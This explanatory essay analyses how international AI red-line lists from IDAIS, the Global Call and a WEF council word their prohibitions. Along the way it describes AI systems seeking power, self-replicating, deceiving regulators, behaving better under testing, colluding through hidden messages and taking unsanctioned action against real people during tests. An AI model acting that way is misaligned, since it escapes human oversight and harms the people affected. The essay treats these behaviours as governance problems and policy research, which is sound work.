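# Why international AI red-line lists mix prohibitions on capabilities, behaviors and uses

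## What AI red lines are and how the three kinds of prohibition differ

An AI red line is a prohibition on building, running or using some kind of artificial intelligence that is meant to hold without exception. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and a policy organization called The Future Society, applies the term to AI uses or behaviors "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Most rules for risky technology let a company go ahead once it has estimated a risk and reduced it to a level that looks tolerable, but a red line does not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law and arms control, where the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition instead of careful management.

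People in the field also use the term more loosely. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats a red line as a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments, which could be a temporary pause. A company that crosses such a threshold, pauses, adds safeguards and resumes has responded as required, but it may still be in breach if the red line is a prohibition.

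Scientists, campaigners and governments all publish lists of red lines. In March 2024, leading AI scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, on self-replication, power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Global Call followed at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urging governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations have signed it. Among governments, all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance,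 and the EU's AI Act bans certain applications outright. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the Human Rights Council for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

These lists overlap a good deal in the hazards they name, but much less in what they forbid. For example, one of the Global Call's sample red lines is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) collects red lines that 76 experts from 16 countries discussed in London in December 2025, and one of them would prohibit any AI system capable of triggering a nuclear launch by itself. The London items drew notable support but not full consensus. A state that owns such a system but keeps every launch decision in human hands would comply with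 the Global Call's wording and violate the London wording. Checking compliance means studying command procedures under the Global Call's version and examining the software under the London version.

### One hazard in four wordings

The same thing can happen with any hazard. Suppose drafters want to prevent an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, from launching a cyberattack on a power grid. They could write the ban in at least four ways.

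| Kind | How the item might read | What suffices for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Capability prohibition | No one may build, release or keep an AI system that can take down a power grid without human help. | The system has the ability, even if it never attacks anything. |
| Behavior prohibition | No AI system may break into a grid operator's computers, whether or not a person asked it to. | The system breaks in. |
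| Use prohibition | No person, company or state may employ AI to attack a power grid. | Someone employs AI for that purpose. |
| Outcome prohibition | No AI system may cause a blackout that kills people. | People die in a blackout that the system caused. |

The main attraction of a capability prohibition is that it applies earliest, before anyone has been harmed. This is also the basis of the main objection to it. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who attacks and how well the target defends itself. Banning a capability can also block its beneficial uses. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might equally help terrorists develop toxins.

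A behavior prohibition allows an AI system to be capable of an act but forbids it from performing that act. It covers an agent that breaks into a network because a criminal told it to, and also one that breaks in because that was a convenient step in an innocent task. Nobody can fine or imprison software, so the developer, operator or user has to answer for what it does. An item that begins "No AI system may" doesn't specify which of them is responsible.

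A use prohibition applies directly to people and organizations, whatever tool they choose. A criminal who attempts an attack with a weak chatbot violates it, but a developer does not violate it merely by building a far more dangerous system. The prohibition also does not cover an AI agent that attacks without being asked, because no person had the forbidden purpose.

An outcome prohibition is defined by the harm caused, regardless of design or intent. Drafters can state that harm in numbers. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk, in Jackson and colleagues' summary, as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law imposes duties to assess and report on that risk and does not ban the event, but a legislature could write a ban around the same figures. The weakness of an outcome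 prohibition is that nobody can establish a breach until the damage has occurred.

The kind of prohibition therefore also determines what an enforcer would need. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) links capability prohibitions to advance testing, use prohibitions to policing conduct, and outcome prohibitions to incident reporting and liability. The paper does not treat behavior as a separate kind, but by the same reasoning, a behavior prohibition would call for records of what systems do in operation and advance tests that try to provoke the forbidden act.

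### A test for sorting items

Headings are a poor guide to which kind an item belongs to, so it is safer to go by the wording. Three questions sort most items:

1. Would a system that can do X, but never does, break the rule? If so, the item is a capability prohibition.
2. Would a system that does X unasked break it? If so, and if ability alone would not, the item is a behavior prohibition.
3. Would a person break it by purpose alone, with any system? If so, it is a use prohibition.

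If the answer to each question is no and only a harmful result would breach the item, the item prohibits an outcome. The second question includes its condition because a system that attacks a grid has also shown that it can. The system would therefore breach a capability prohibition too, but that breach dates from the day somebody built or released it. The kind of prohibition depends on the least that would be enough to breach it.

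Some items need two of these answers, which makes them hybrids. They come in two forms with opposite effects. The Global Call would prohibit deploying AI systems whose persuasive abilities exceed those of human experts "and that are used to manipulate large populations". Both facts must hold, so the item is narrower than a ban on either. The London experts' item on autonomous weapons works the other way. It forbids using AI to select or attack human targets without meaningful human control, and it also bars the deployment of any system that cannot tell combatants from civilians. Either fact is enough. (This last part is an oddity, a prohibition based on an ability that the system lacks.)

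The cyberattack item in the IDAIS statement is harder to classify. It prohibits any AI system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm. "Able to" makes it a capability prohibition, but the harm clause adds an outcome. Showing that a system can break into a bank is not enough to show that it crosses the red line, because someone must still estimate how much harm the break-in would cause. It seems fairest to call the item a hybrid of capability and outcome, though a reader who thinks the harm clause only describes the size of the attack could reasonably disagree.

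Small changes to a red line can change what kind of prohibition it is, as the London report's three items on steganography show. Steganography is the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, and AI systems might use it to coordinate without their overseers noticing. Under loss of control, the report bans the collusion itself so that models "cannot develop or employ hidden communication channels", which is a ban on conduct with an aim about ability. Under cyber-offense, it bans the deployment of models that exhibit the capability, which is a plain capability prohibition. Under critical infrastructure, it bans the capability only in models that someone is considering for use in infrastructure, so this capability prohibition depends on where people put the system.

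### Uplift, propensity and threshold

Three more terms recur in red-line lists and in the tests that people would use to enforce them.

Uplift is how much a system raises a person's ability to do something, compared with not having it. If 5 novices in 100 could break into a practice network using ordinary web search, and 25 in 100 could do it with an AI model's help, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. The London participants recommended controlled studies of roughly this design, which compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The IDAIS item on weapons of mass destruction depends on uplift because it prohibits systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design them. Jackson and colleagues criticize the similar phrase "meaningful uplift" because, although it identifies the right danger, it includes no number that an enforcer could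 apply consistently. A single number may also be hard to find. They report that in cyberattacks, AI can make each step more likely to succeed, let an attacker make more attempts in the same time, enable novices to carry out attacks, and help coordinate the stages. The mix of these effects varies by type of attack.

Propensity is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do. A model that can break out of a test environment might do so in one run out of a thousand, or in half of them. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Because the actions were unsanctioned, they are evidence about propensity as well as capability, but the count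 can't be turned into a rate without knowing how often the agents had the chance to act this way. Scientists distinguish the two ideas when they draft carefully. The IDAIS item on deception covers systems that mislead their designers or regulators about their "likelihood or capability" to cross the other lines, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both dangerous capability and propensity. Propensity is irrelevant to whether a system breaches a capability prohibition, but it is the best available predictor of whether a system will breach a behavior prohibition.

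A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a duty or ban begins. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on estimated risk, such as a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Aviation already has such rules. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly that reliably, so companies mostly set capability thresholds. OpenAI's policy, for instance, is to halt further development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offense capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Regulators also use a cruder stand-in, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose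 model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk.

Computation is easy to measure but predicts capability imperfectly, and capability predicts risk imperfectly. Koessler and colleagues therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. One researcher in the interview study saw the same problem in red lines against runaway AI self-improvement, which become less relevant to the danger that prompted them as they are made more concrete. A threshold is not necessarily a red line. Crossing the EU's computation threshold brings extra duties, and OpenAI's halt ends once the safeguards are in place.

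### No agreed scheme

The division into capability, behavior, use and outcome is one of several. The Global Call and the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the work of an expert council, both divide red lines into uses and behaviors. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the organization of national parliaments, divides them into uses and capabilities, and The Future Society into applications, capabilities and behaviors. Schwab and colleagues sort national prohibitions into capability, use and outcome. They reason that legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so a division into behaviors and uses would put almost every law in a single class. Zeng, Guan and colleagues instead distinguish between advanced AI and the "AI actors" responsible for it.

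The different schemes probably don't come from rival camps, since The Future Society is connected to all three. It helps run the campaign, which uses two classes, published the London report, which uses three, and employs someone who co-wrote the capability, use and outcome scheme. The terms also change when other organizations repeat them. When the IPU describes the Global Call, the campaign's "uses or behaviors" become what a system may be "built or used to do", although a rule about building a system differs from a rule about its behavior. The campaign itself invites this reading by explaining behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", which is a definition of capability.

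### Three explanations for the mixture

Coalition politics may explain why the lists mix kinds of prohibition. A list needs signatories, and adding an item wins them more easily than removing one. Human rights groups worry about what states and companies do to people, so they would ask for prohibitions on uses, while researchers who worry about losing control of AI would ask for prohibitions on capabilities and behaviors. If this is right, the drafting record should show different groups asking for different kinds of prohibition. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organization, offers some support. It names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing among the practices on which it sees broad agreement, and all of these are uses. But it also names systems designed to manipulate behavior, where design matters as well as use, and one organization cannot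 establish a pattern.

Coalition politics may also affect the wording of a single item. Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity when parties who disagree leave wording open on purpose so that all of them can sign. The Global Call endorses no specific red line and leaves exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, while describing red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Its public wording is consistent with constructive ambiguity, but also with the ordinary order of work, in which a campaign settles the principle before experts settle the text.

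The second explanation is that the drafters confused the three kinds of prohibition. If so, some labels should contradict the wording beneath them, such as a capability prohibition under the heading of behavior. The campaign's gloss on behaviors does this, but it is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems, because people who understand a distinction can still blur it when they write for the public. Confusion is more plausible if the contradictions persist in texts that specialists drafted slowly, and less plausible if the people who mix the kinds draw the distinction correctly elsewhere.

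The third explanation is that the mixture is a layered design, in which drafters deliberately cover one hazard with bans at several points. To protect the power grid, for example, a capability prohibition would keep the most dangerous agents from release, a behavior prohibition would cover agents whose abilities the testers had missed, and a use prohibition would cover criminals who used weaker or stolen systems. This explanation predicts that the same hazard will appear at several levels. Coalition politics predicts the same up to a point, since two constituencies might each bring their own ban on AI cyberattacks. But a coalition has little reason to link the levels, for instance with a clause that requires closer monitoring after release if a system fails a pre-release test, or one that sends a system back for testing if it commits an intrusion in operation. Without such links, repeated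 coverage of one hazard is only weak evidence that anyone planned it.

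## How scientists' statements word their red lines

The scientists' lists are a good first test of these explanations because fewer kinds of people had to agree on them than on a campaign's list or a treaty. The main series of statements comes from the IDAIS meetings, which bring together senior computer scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and the West. The participants first called for red lines at a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, but did not name any. Their statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. They wanted an AI system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and they wanted developers to satisfy regulators beforehand that a system "will not cross" one. The participants named five red lines at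 the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024.

### The Beijing list

IDAIS presented the Beijing items as a "non-exhaustive list" of red lines "in AI development". Under three of them, no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or keep misleading its designers and regulators about the other red lines. The wording changes for power seeking, where no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly, and again for weapons, where no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction.

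The power-seeking item is the only one that plainly prohibits a behavior. A system capable of renting servers, earning money and lobbying officials would comply as long as it never did these things to gain undue power. Somebody would have to decide what "unduly" means, since a trading agent adds to the resources under its control whenever it does its job well. The wording also seems to require a purpose. If millions of people came to rely on a system's advice, the system would have a great deal of influence but might not have acted to get it.

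None of the five red lines plainly prohibits a use. The scientists mention misuse and unsafe "use" of AI in their introduction, but a terrorist who asks a weak chatbot for help with a nerve agent and gets none does not cross any of the lines. This is probably because the statement is about development. Its enforcement plan applies to developers and the governments that supervise them. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, international auditors would check national rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

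### Hard cases

The replication item is a capability prohibition with an exception for approved copying, but approval doesn't change what software can do. An agent that can copy itself to a new server with its operator's approval can normally also do so without it. To make the agent unable to copy itself without approval, the operator needs a barrier outside the model, such as a password that only a person holds. The item then becomes a rule about the model, its permissions and its hardware together, so the same model could comply in one company and violate the rule in another. A reader could instead treat the item as a ban on unapproved copying, which is a behavior prohibition, but then the words "be able to" would be redundant.

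The word "assistance" adds another problem. Suppose a company tells an agent to train a better successor and leaves it to do so without help. The agent has approval but no assistance. If the item requires both, an agent that can do this crosses the line even though the company asked for the successor. If either is enough, it doesn't. The stricter reading seems closer to the text, and the choice matters because the item extends to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which covers automated AI research as well as copying. The scientists also didn't specify whose approval counts, so a thief who steals a model and orders it to copy itself has given explicit human approval.

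The cyberattack item, the hybrid of capability and outcome discussed earlier, uses damage as its condition. A system can cross this red line before any losses occur, but an evaluator's estimate of those losses depends on the victims as well as the system. If banks repair their software, a model that used to cross the line may no longer do so, and an unchanged model could start to cross it if carelessly written software becomes more common. The scientists gave no figure for "serious financial losses". Their word "autonomously" excludes a system that multiplies the damage a skilled criminal can do but still needs the criminal to direct it.

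It is hard to say when a system would first breach the weapons item. A model that could help design a pathogen does not increase anyone's ability if it is kept on an isolated computer or reliably refuses to help. Once people can get its help, their ability has increased, even if nobody has asked yet. The item is therefore stricter than a behavior prohibition and looser than a pure capability prohibition. Compliance depends on a system's safeguards and on who has access to it.

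The final clause of the weapons item, about violating "the biological or chemical weapons convention", has two readings. It could mean that AI systems must not violate the conventions, which would be an odd behavior prohibition because the conventions bind states and software cannot be a party to them. It could also mean that AI systems must not increase the ability of actors to violate the conventions. This reading makes better legal sense, at least where the actors are states, and would extend the item from designing weapons to producing and stockpiling them, but the comma before "or" counts against it. Neither reading forbids a person to use AI for weapons, and the item seems best described as a hybrid of capability and behavior prohibitions.

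The deception item refers to the other four, so it has the same problems. It is also narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns only what designers and regulators believe about the other red lines. A chatbot that lies to customers about a product is not covered. The item also doesn't require a lie, since a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary work could consistently mislead its testers without any intent they could identify.

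The last item, on deception, refers back to the other four red lines and also mixes two ideas of what it means to cross one. The scientists wrote of a system's "likelihood" of crossing a line, which makes sense if crossing is something the system does, as it is for power seeking. But a system crosses the replication and cyberattack lines by having an ability, and a finished system either has the ability or lacks it. The scientists may have been thinking of acts when they wrote the last item and of abilities when they wrote the others, which would be mild evidence of confusion. But the deception item is also the best sign of planning in the list. Regulators would rely on tests to enforce the other four lines, and a system that could fool the testers would make those tests worthless, so a layered design would include a prohibition that protects the others in this way.

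### Restatements by people close to the meeting

People who helped organize the Beijing meeting have since described its list in incompatible ways. FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose Safe AI Forum project hosted the meeting, writes in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists want to stop anyone from developing AI "systems that can" copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or mislead their developers, or that enable weapons building and cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organizers' own account of the meetings, contains almost the same sentence.

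FAR.AI's summary turns the whole list into a ban on building systems with certain abilities. This matters most for power seeking, because a system that can seek power but never does would comply with the scientists' wording and violate FAR.AI's. The summary also drops the damage condition and the words "unduly" and "consistently", so it would prohibit many more systems. It covers systems that enable cyberattacks, which would include a tool that a criminal uses, whereas the scientists wrote about systems that execute cyberattacks by themselves.

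Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the dialogues, instead described red lines in terms of what a system does. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports that he told journalists in Hong Kong that AI systems need "behavioral red lines", and that these were a result of the dialogues. His examples were replicating without permission, breaking into other computer systems and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He also thought it reasonable for governments to demand evidence before release that a system is "not going to do these things".

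That demand may explain why people who know the list well can describe it either way. The most convincing evidence that a system will not do something is that it cannot, so a regulator who wants near-certainty before release might ask for much the same proof under a behavior prohibition as under a capability prohibition. The two prohibitions differ when a developer admits that a system has the ability but argues that its training will reliably prevent the act. For cyberattacks, that argument fails at once under the Beijing wording but could succeed under Russell's.

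### The later statements

IDAIS's September 2024 statement from Venice, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. It did not reword those red lines, but it added "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability indicating that a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would submit a safety case (a quantitative argument that the system's design is safe), and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release.

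This arrangement treats a capability as a warning sign, separate from the red line itself. The warning must be of either an act or a still greater capability, and the text allows both, since a model may cross a line by acting and may come close to one by becoming more capable. The Venice statement is still the clearest support in the series for layered design, because the results of the capability tests determine how much assurance the developer must provide next. But these links appear only in the enforcement plan, which the scientists wrote six months after the list of red lines.

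By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the wording had shifted to behavior. IDAIS says the scientists there called for red lines on "actions AI must never take", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an AI safety organization whose chief executive signed the statement, calls them "global verifiable behavioral red lines". The signatories also distinguished capability from propensity, writing that some AI systems already show both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. If the red lines cover only actions, a test that reveals a capability is evidence of danger but does not show that a system has crossed a line.

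The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, does not use the term "red line". Its text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a bilingual notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. The statement addresses the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors for cyberattacks and biological attacks. According to the scientists, some frontier systems could already carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and controlled studies had found that AI helped substantially more than internet access alone in writing virology protocols.

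They responded with capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, though the delays are "not necessarily permanent". For models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, they recommended access controls such as identity checks. They would limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until broader defenses mature.

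This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the Beijing list. In 2024 the scientists wrote that no system should be able to execute seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, and they made no exception for customers who verify their identity. In 2026 they assumed that such systems, or systems close to them, exist, and addressed who may use them. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the London signatories included all four founders of the series, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had also signed in Beijing. They may have seen the London measures as emergency steps on a narrower problem, since they still warned of a later loss of control. Even so, a temporary delay and access limited to vetted users are ways of managing a risk, not prohibitions.

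### The World Economic Forum council's nine examples

Russell sets out his behavioral version most fully in a March 2025 article written with eight other members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI. The council had already discussed red lines in the Forum's white paper *AI Value Alignment* (2024), which treats them as limits on "acceptable AI behaviour" and does not separate behavior from use. The white paper lists the article's eight other contributors as council members, but not Russell, so the article's separation of the two may have come from him, although the list is not proof.

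The World Economic Forum contributors define unacceptable uses as ways in which people might misuse AI, and unacceptable behaviors as "actions that AI systems must not take", whether or not a person asked for them. In their example, the EU's AI Act restricts how people may use AI video surveillance, whereas an AI agent must not spy through webcams even if that would help with a legitimate request. They separate the two because the rules would be enforced differently. Rules on use would typically work like other laws on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. Rules on behavior could work more like safety rules for machinery, with design requirements beforehand as well as penalties afterwards, depending on the severity of the harm and the feasibility of preventing it.

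The scheme has no class for capabilities. A system that could copy itself without human help, but never did, would cross the Beijing replication line but comply with the council's, under which AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The cyber items also differ. The council's item forbids unauthorized access even when it causes no damage, so a system that carried out a single harmless break-in would breach it, while a system that could empty a bank but never attacked one would comply. The Beijing item would prohibit the second system and allow the first, provided the first could do nothing worse than the harmless break-in.

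The contributors may have had a practical reason to prefer prohibiting behaviors rather than capabilities. They want red lines to raise the standard of safety engineering, and they say compliance should require more than simple output filters. Developers would make a safety case before release, ideally with a formal proof. Developers can satisfy either kind of prohibition by building a weaker system, but they can also satisfy a behavior prohibition by learning to keep a powerful system under control.

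Six of the nine examples are plain behavior prohibitions: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, physically attacking humans, impersonating a human, unauthorized surveillance and disclosing private information. Some have exceptions. An AI system may disclose private information if the law requires it, and physical attacks are "(possibly)" acceptable in authorized settings such as regulated military applications.

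The other three items are hybrids. AI systems must not facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction "by malicious actors", so a breach requires both an act by the system and a person with a bad purpose. The defamation item concerns AI-generated content that harms someone's reputation, so it depends on an outcome as well as an act. Discrimination is the hardest to classify. It is something a system does, but the contributors include bias "whether intentional or inadvertent", and inadvertent bias often becomes visible only in the results of many decisions.

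The contributors set three criteria for a good red line. The forbidden behavior should be well defined and measurable, violations should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply consistently across contexts, countries and periods. They admit that some of their examples fall short, and the ones they discuss are the same three hybrids. Whether advice on weapons counts as effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Defamation law has gray areas and differs between jurisdictions, and the categories of people that discrimination law protects also differ between jurisdictions. These items are probably hard both to define and to classify because a breach depends on facts outside the system. The contributors also stress that they are not necessarily advocating any of the nine examples as regulation.

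### The items by kind

| Kind | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | World Economic Forum council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability prohibition | Replication or improvement; deception | None |
| Behavior prohibition | Power seeking | Self-replication; breaking into computer systems; physical attacks; impersonation; surveillance; private information |
| Use prohibition | None | None |
| Outcome prohibition | None | None |
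| Hybrid item | Cyberattacks (capability and outcome); weapons (capability and behavior) | Advice on weapons (behavior and use); defamation (behavior and outcome); discrimination (behavior and outcome) |

A bargain between human rights groups and safety researchers cannot have produced the mixture in the Beijing column, because IDAIS lists no human rights organization among the signatories. Other forms of coalition politics remain possible. The signatories included academics and company leaders, such as Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The statement may use a milder verb for power seeking because some of them would not accept a ban on the ability, but nothing in the text confirms or excludes this.

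Readers also cannot tell from the wording alone how carefully the scientists chose it. Someone who writes that a system should not "be able to" do something may want to ban the ability, or may just be writing an emphatic "must not". The meeting lasted two days. According to FAR.AI, the first day's discussion culminated in the statement, and the scientists presented the red lines to Chinese officials on the second day. That would have left little time to debate the wording unless the organizers had brought a draft.

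Individual signatories' statements elsewhere help only a little. Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing statement, puts "Human Redlines" next to "AI Redlines" in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of undated slides. At least one signatory has therefore thought about prohibitions on people separately, though perhaps only after signing. Russell signed a text with "be able to" in three of its five items, and ten months later he described the results of the dialogues as behavioral red lines. He may have changed his mind about what to prohibit, or he may never have read those items as bans on an ability.

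## How campaign lists word their red lines

A campaign has to win over a wider public than a meeting of scientists does, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* names no specific red lines in its main letter. The letter warns of engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, mass unemployment and other dangers, and urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". The examples are in a separate FAQ, which the campaign notes may not reflect every signatory's views. A signature on the letter therefore shows support for having red lines, but not for any particular one.

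The FAQ gives ten examples, six listed as uses and four as behaviors. The table compares each label with the kind of prohibition the example amounts to, based on the minimum needed to breach it.

| Example | Campaign's label | What the wording forbids | Kind by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use |
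| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying and using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
| Human impersonation | Use | Using and deploying systems that deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human | Behavior |
| Children's safety | Use | AI-generated sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Hybrid (use and behavior) |
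| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Deploying systems that out-persuade experts and that people use to manipulate large populations | Hybrid (capability and use) |
| Cyber malicious use | Behavior | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behavior | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons or violate the weapons conventions | Behavior |
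| Self-replication | Behavior | Developing and deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without authorization | Capability |
| Termination principle | Behavior | Developing systems that nobody could shut down at once after losing control of them | Capability |

The label matches the wording in four cases, matches part of it in two, and contradicts it in the other four.

### The examples labeled as uses

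The first three examples plainly prohibit uses. A state that gives a crude computer program the authority to launch nuclear missiles violates the nuclear item even if the program never orders a launch. The weapons item covers killing "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability", so lawyers could argue about whether it allows a weapon that lacks only one of these.

The impersonation example is about how systems behave. If a company's AI customer service agent tells callers that it is a person, the company has deployed a system that deceives users, even if nobody at the company intended this. A fraudster who orders a chatbot to pose as a human also violates the rule, but only if the chatbot complies.

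The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, published the guest post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* on the day the campaign launched. The post, which does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views, separates rules on use from rules on behavior. Its rule on use forbids people to direct a system to impersonate someone. Its rule on behavior forbids a system to claim to be human, even when a user instructs it to. The FAQ's example is closer to the rule on behavior, but the FAQ lists it under uses.

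The children's safety example begins with the ungrammatical phrase "Prohibiting the use of AI systems from generating". It seems to combine two sentences, perhaps one that prohibits people from using AI to generate sexual abuse material and one that prohibits AI systems from generating it. The difference matters if a model produces such an image in response to an innocent request, because no person intended to create the material. The best reading is probably that either a person's misuse or a system's act breaches the red line.

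This example also contains duties that are not prohibitions. The campaign wants child-facing systems to be assessed for their effects on children's rights before deployment and monitored continuously afterwards, because the harms build up and may not be visible at first. This covers the hazard both before and after release, as a layered design would. But the campaign doesn't specify what should happen if an assessment goes badly, or whether problems found in monitoring should trigger another assessment.

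### The persuasion example

The persuasion item applies only when a system has superhuman ability and is used for mass manipulation. A government that floods an election with propaganda from a mediocre chatbot would therefore comply. A company whose system is more persuasive than any expert but only helps people stop smoking would also comply, as would a lobbyist who uses the same system to manipulate a single judge.

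The drafters may have wanted both conditions, since the one about ability excludes ordinary advertising software and the one about use excludes harmless persuasion. But the item prohibits deployment, and on the day of release a regulator can test how persuasive a system is, not what people will do with it. If a developer releases a system in January and a political party uses it to manipulate millions of voters in June, the wording allows two readings. Either the January release was a breach that nobody could have established at the time, or "deployment" means the party's own operation of the system and the developer is not responsible.

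The item also applies only if a system's abilities "demonstrably" exceed those of experts. This protects developers from accusations based on guesswork, but it also means that somebody must have demonstrated the ability. A developer that never tests its models for persuasion would be safer from this rule than one that tests them carefully, unless regulators or outsiders can run the tests themselves.

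Drafters could avoid most of these problems by splitting the item in two. A capability prohibition would ban the release of any system above a stated level of persuasiveness, and a use prohibition would ban mass manipulation with any AI system. But together they would prohibit far more than the current wording, including the system that helps smokers, and fewer governments might accept them.

### The examples labeled as behaviors

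Each of the four behavior examples forbids people to develop, deploy or release a certain kind of system, rather than directly forbidding the system's behavior. The kind of prohibition therefore depends on how the example describes the system.

The self-replication example bans systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization, so an agent that could copy itself would violate it even if it never did. The campaign credits the item to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, evidently the Beijing list. It dropped that list's condition about human "assistance", so its version doesn't raise the question of whether an agent may build its own successor unaided once somebody has approved the project. It still has the harder problem that authorization doesn't change what an agent can do.

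A commenter suggested that the most important red line would be on superintelligence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and is one of the campaign's lead organizers, replied that the campaign included self-improvement because it also wanted to cover the precursors of superintelligence. A capability prohibition suits this aim because it applies before a system has started to improve itself.

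The weapons example is the closest of the four to a behavior prohibition, because a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens that reliably refuses to help does not "facilitate" anything. But the ban is on deployment, so a regulator would have to predict whether the model will help, mainly from tests that try to provoke it into helping. The Beijing statement was ambiguous about who might violate the weapons conventions. The campaign resolved this in its FAQ by treating the AI systems as the possible violators, although that reading makes less legal sense.

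The cyber example is the most muddled because it mixes all three kinds of prohibition. It is listed under behaviors and titled "Cyber malicious use", but its first sentence restricts a capability by banning the uncontrolled release of agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". This prohibition is weaker than the Beijing item because the word "uncontrolled" still allows developers to supply such agents to customers they have vetted.

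The campaign explains behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", which describes three of these four examples well, but neither the explanation nor the examples match the heading. The FAQ also presents companies' safety frameworks as an early form of red lines on behavior and quotes OpenAI's rule for models above a critical level of cyber-offense capability.

A more innocent explanation is that "can" here means "may". The same sentence describes uses as how people "are allowed to use" AI systems, so both halves could be about permission. In *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, the technology journalist Fiona Jackson (2025) read it this way, writing that red lines would limit what AI systems are "allowed to do". But a few paragraphs later, her example of a behavior is AI's "ability" to develop chemical weapons or replicate itself.

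Other reporters changed the categories differently. Fast Company's *The time for AI self regulation is over* (2025) expanded the second heading to "unacceptable behaviours, capabilities or actions", which better describes the items under it. A launch report on SpaceDaily described red lines only as bans on uses, and listed cyberattacks among the possible uses of AI.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

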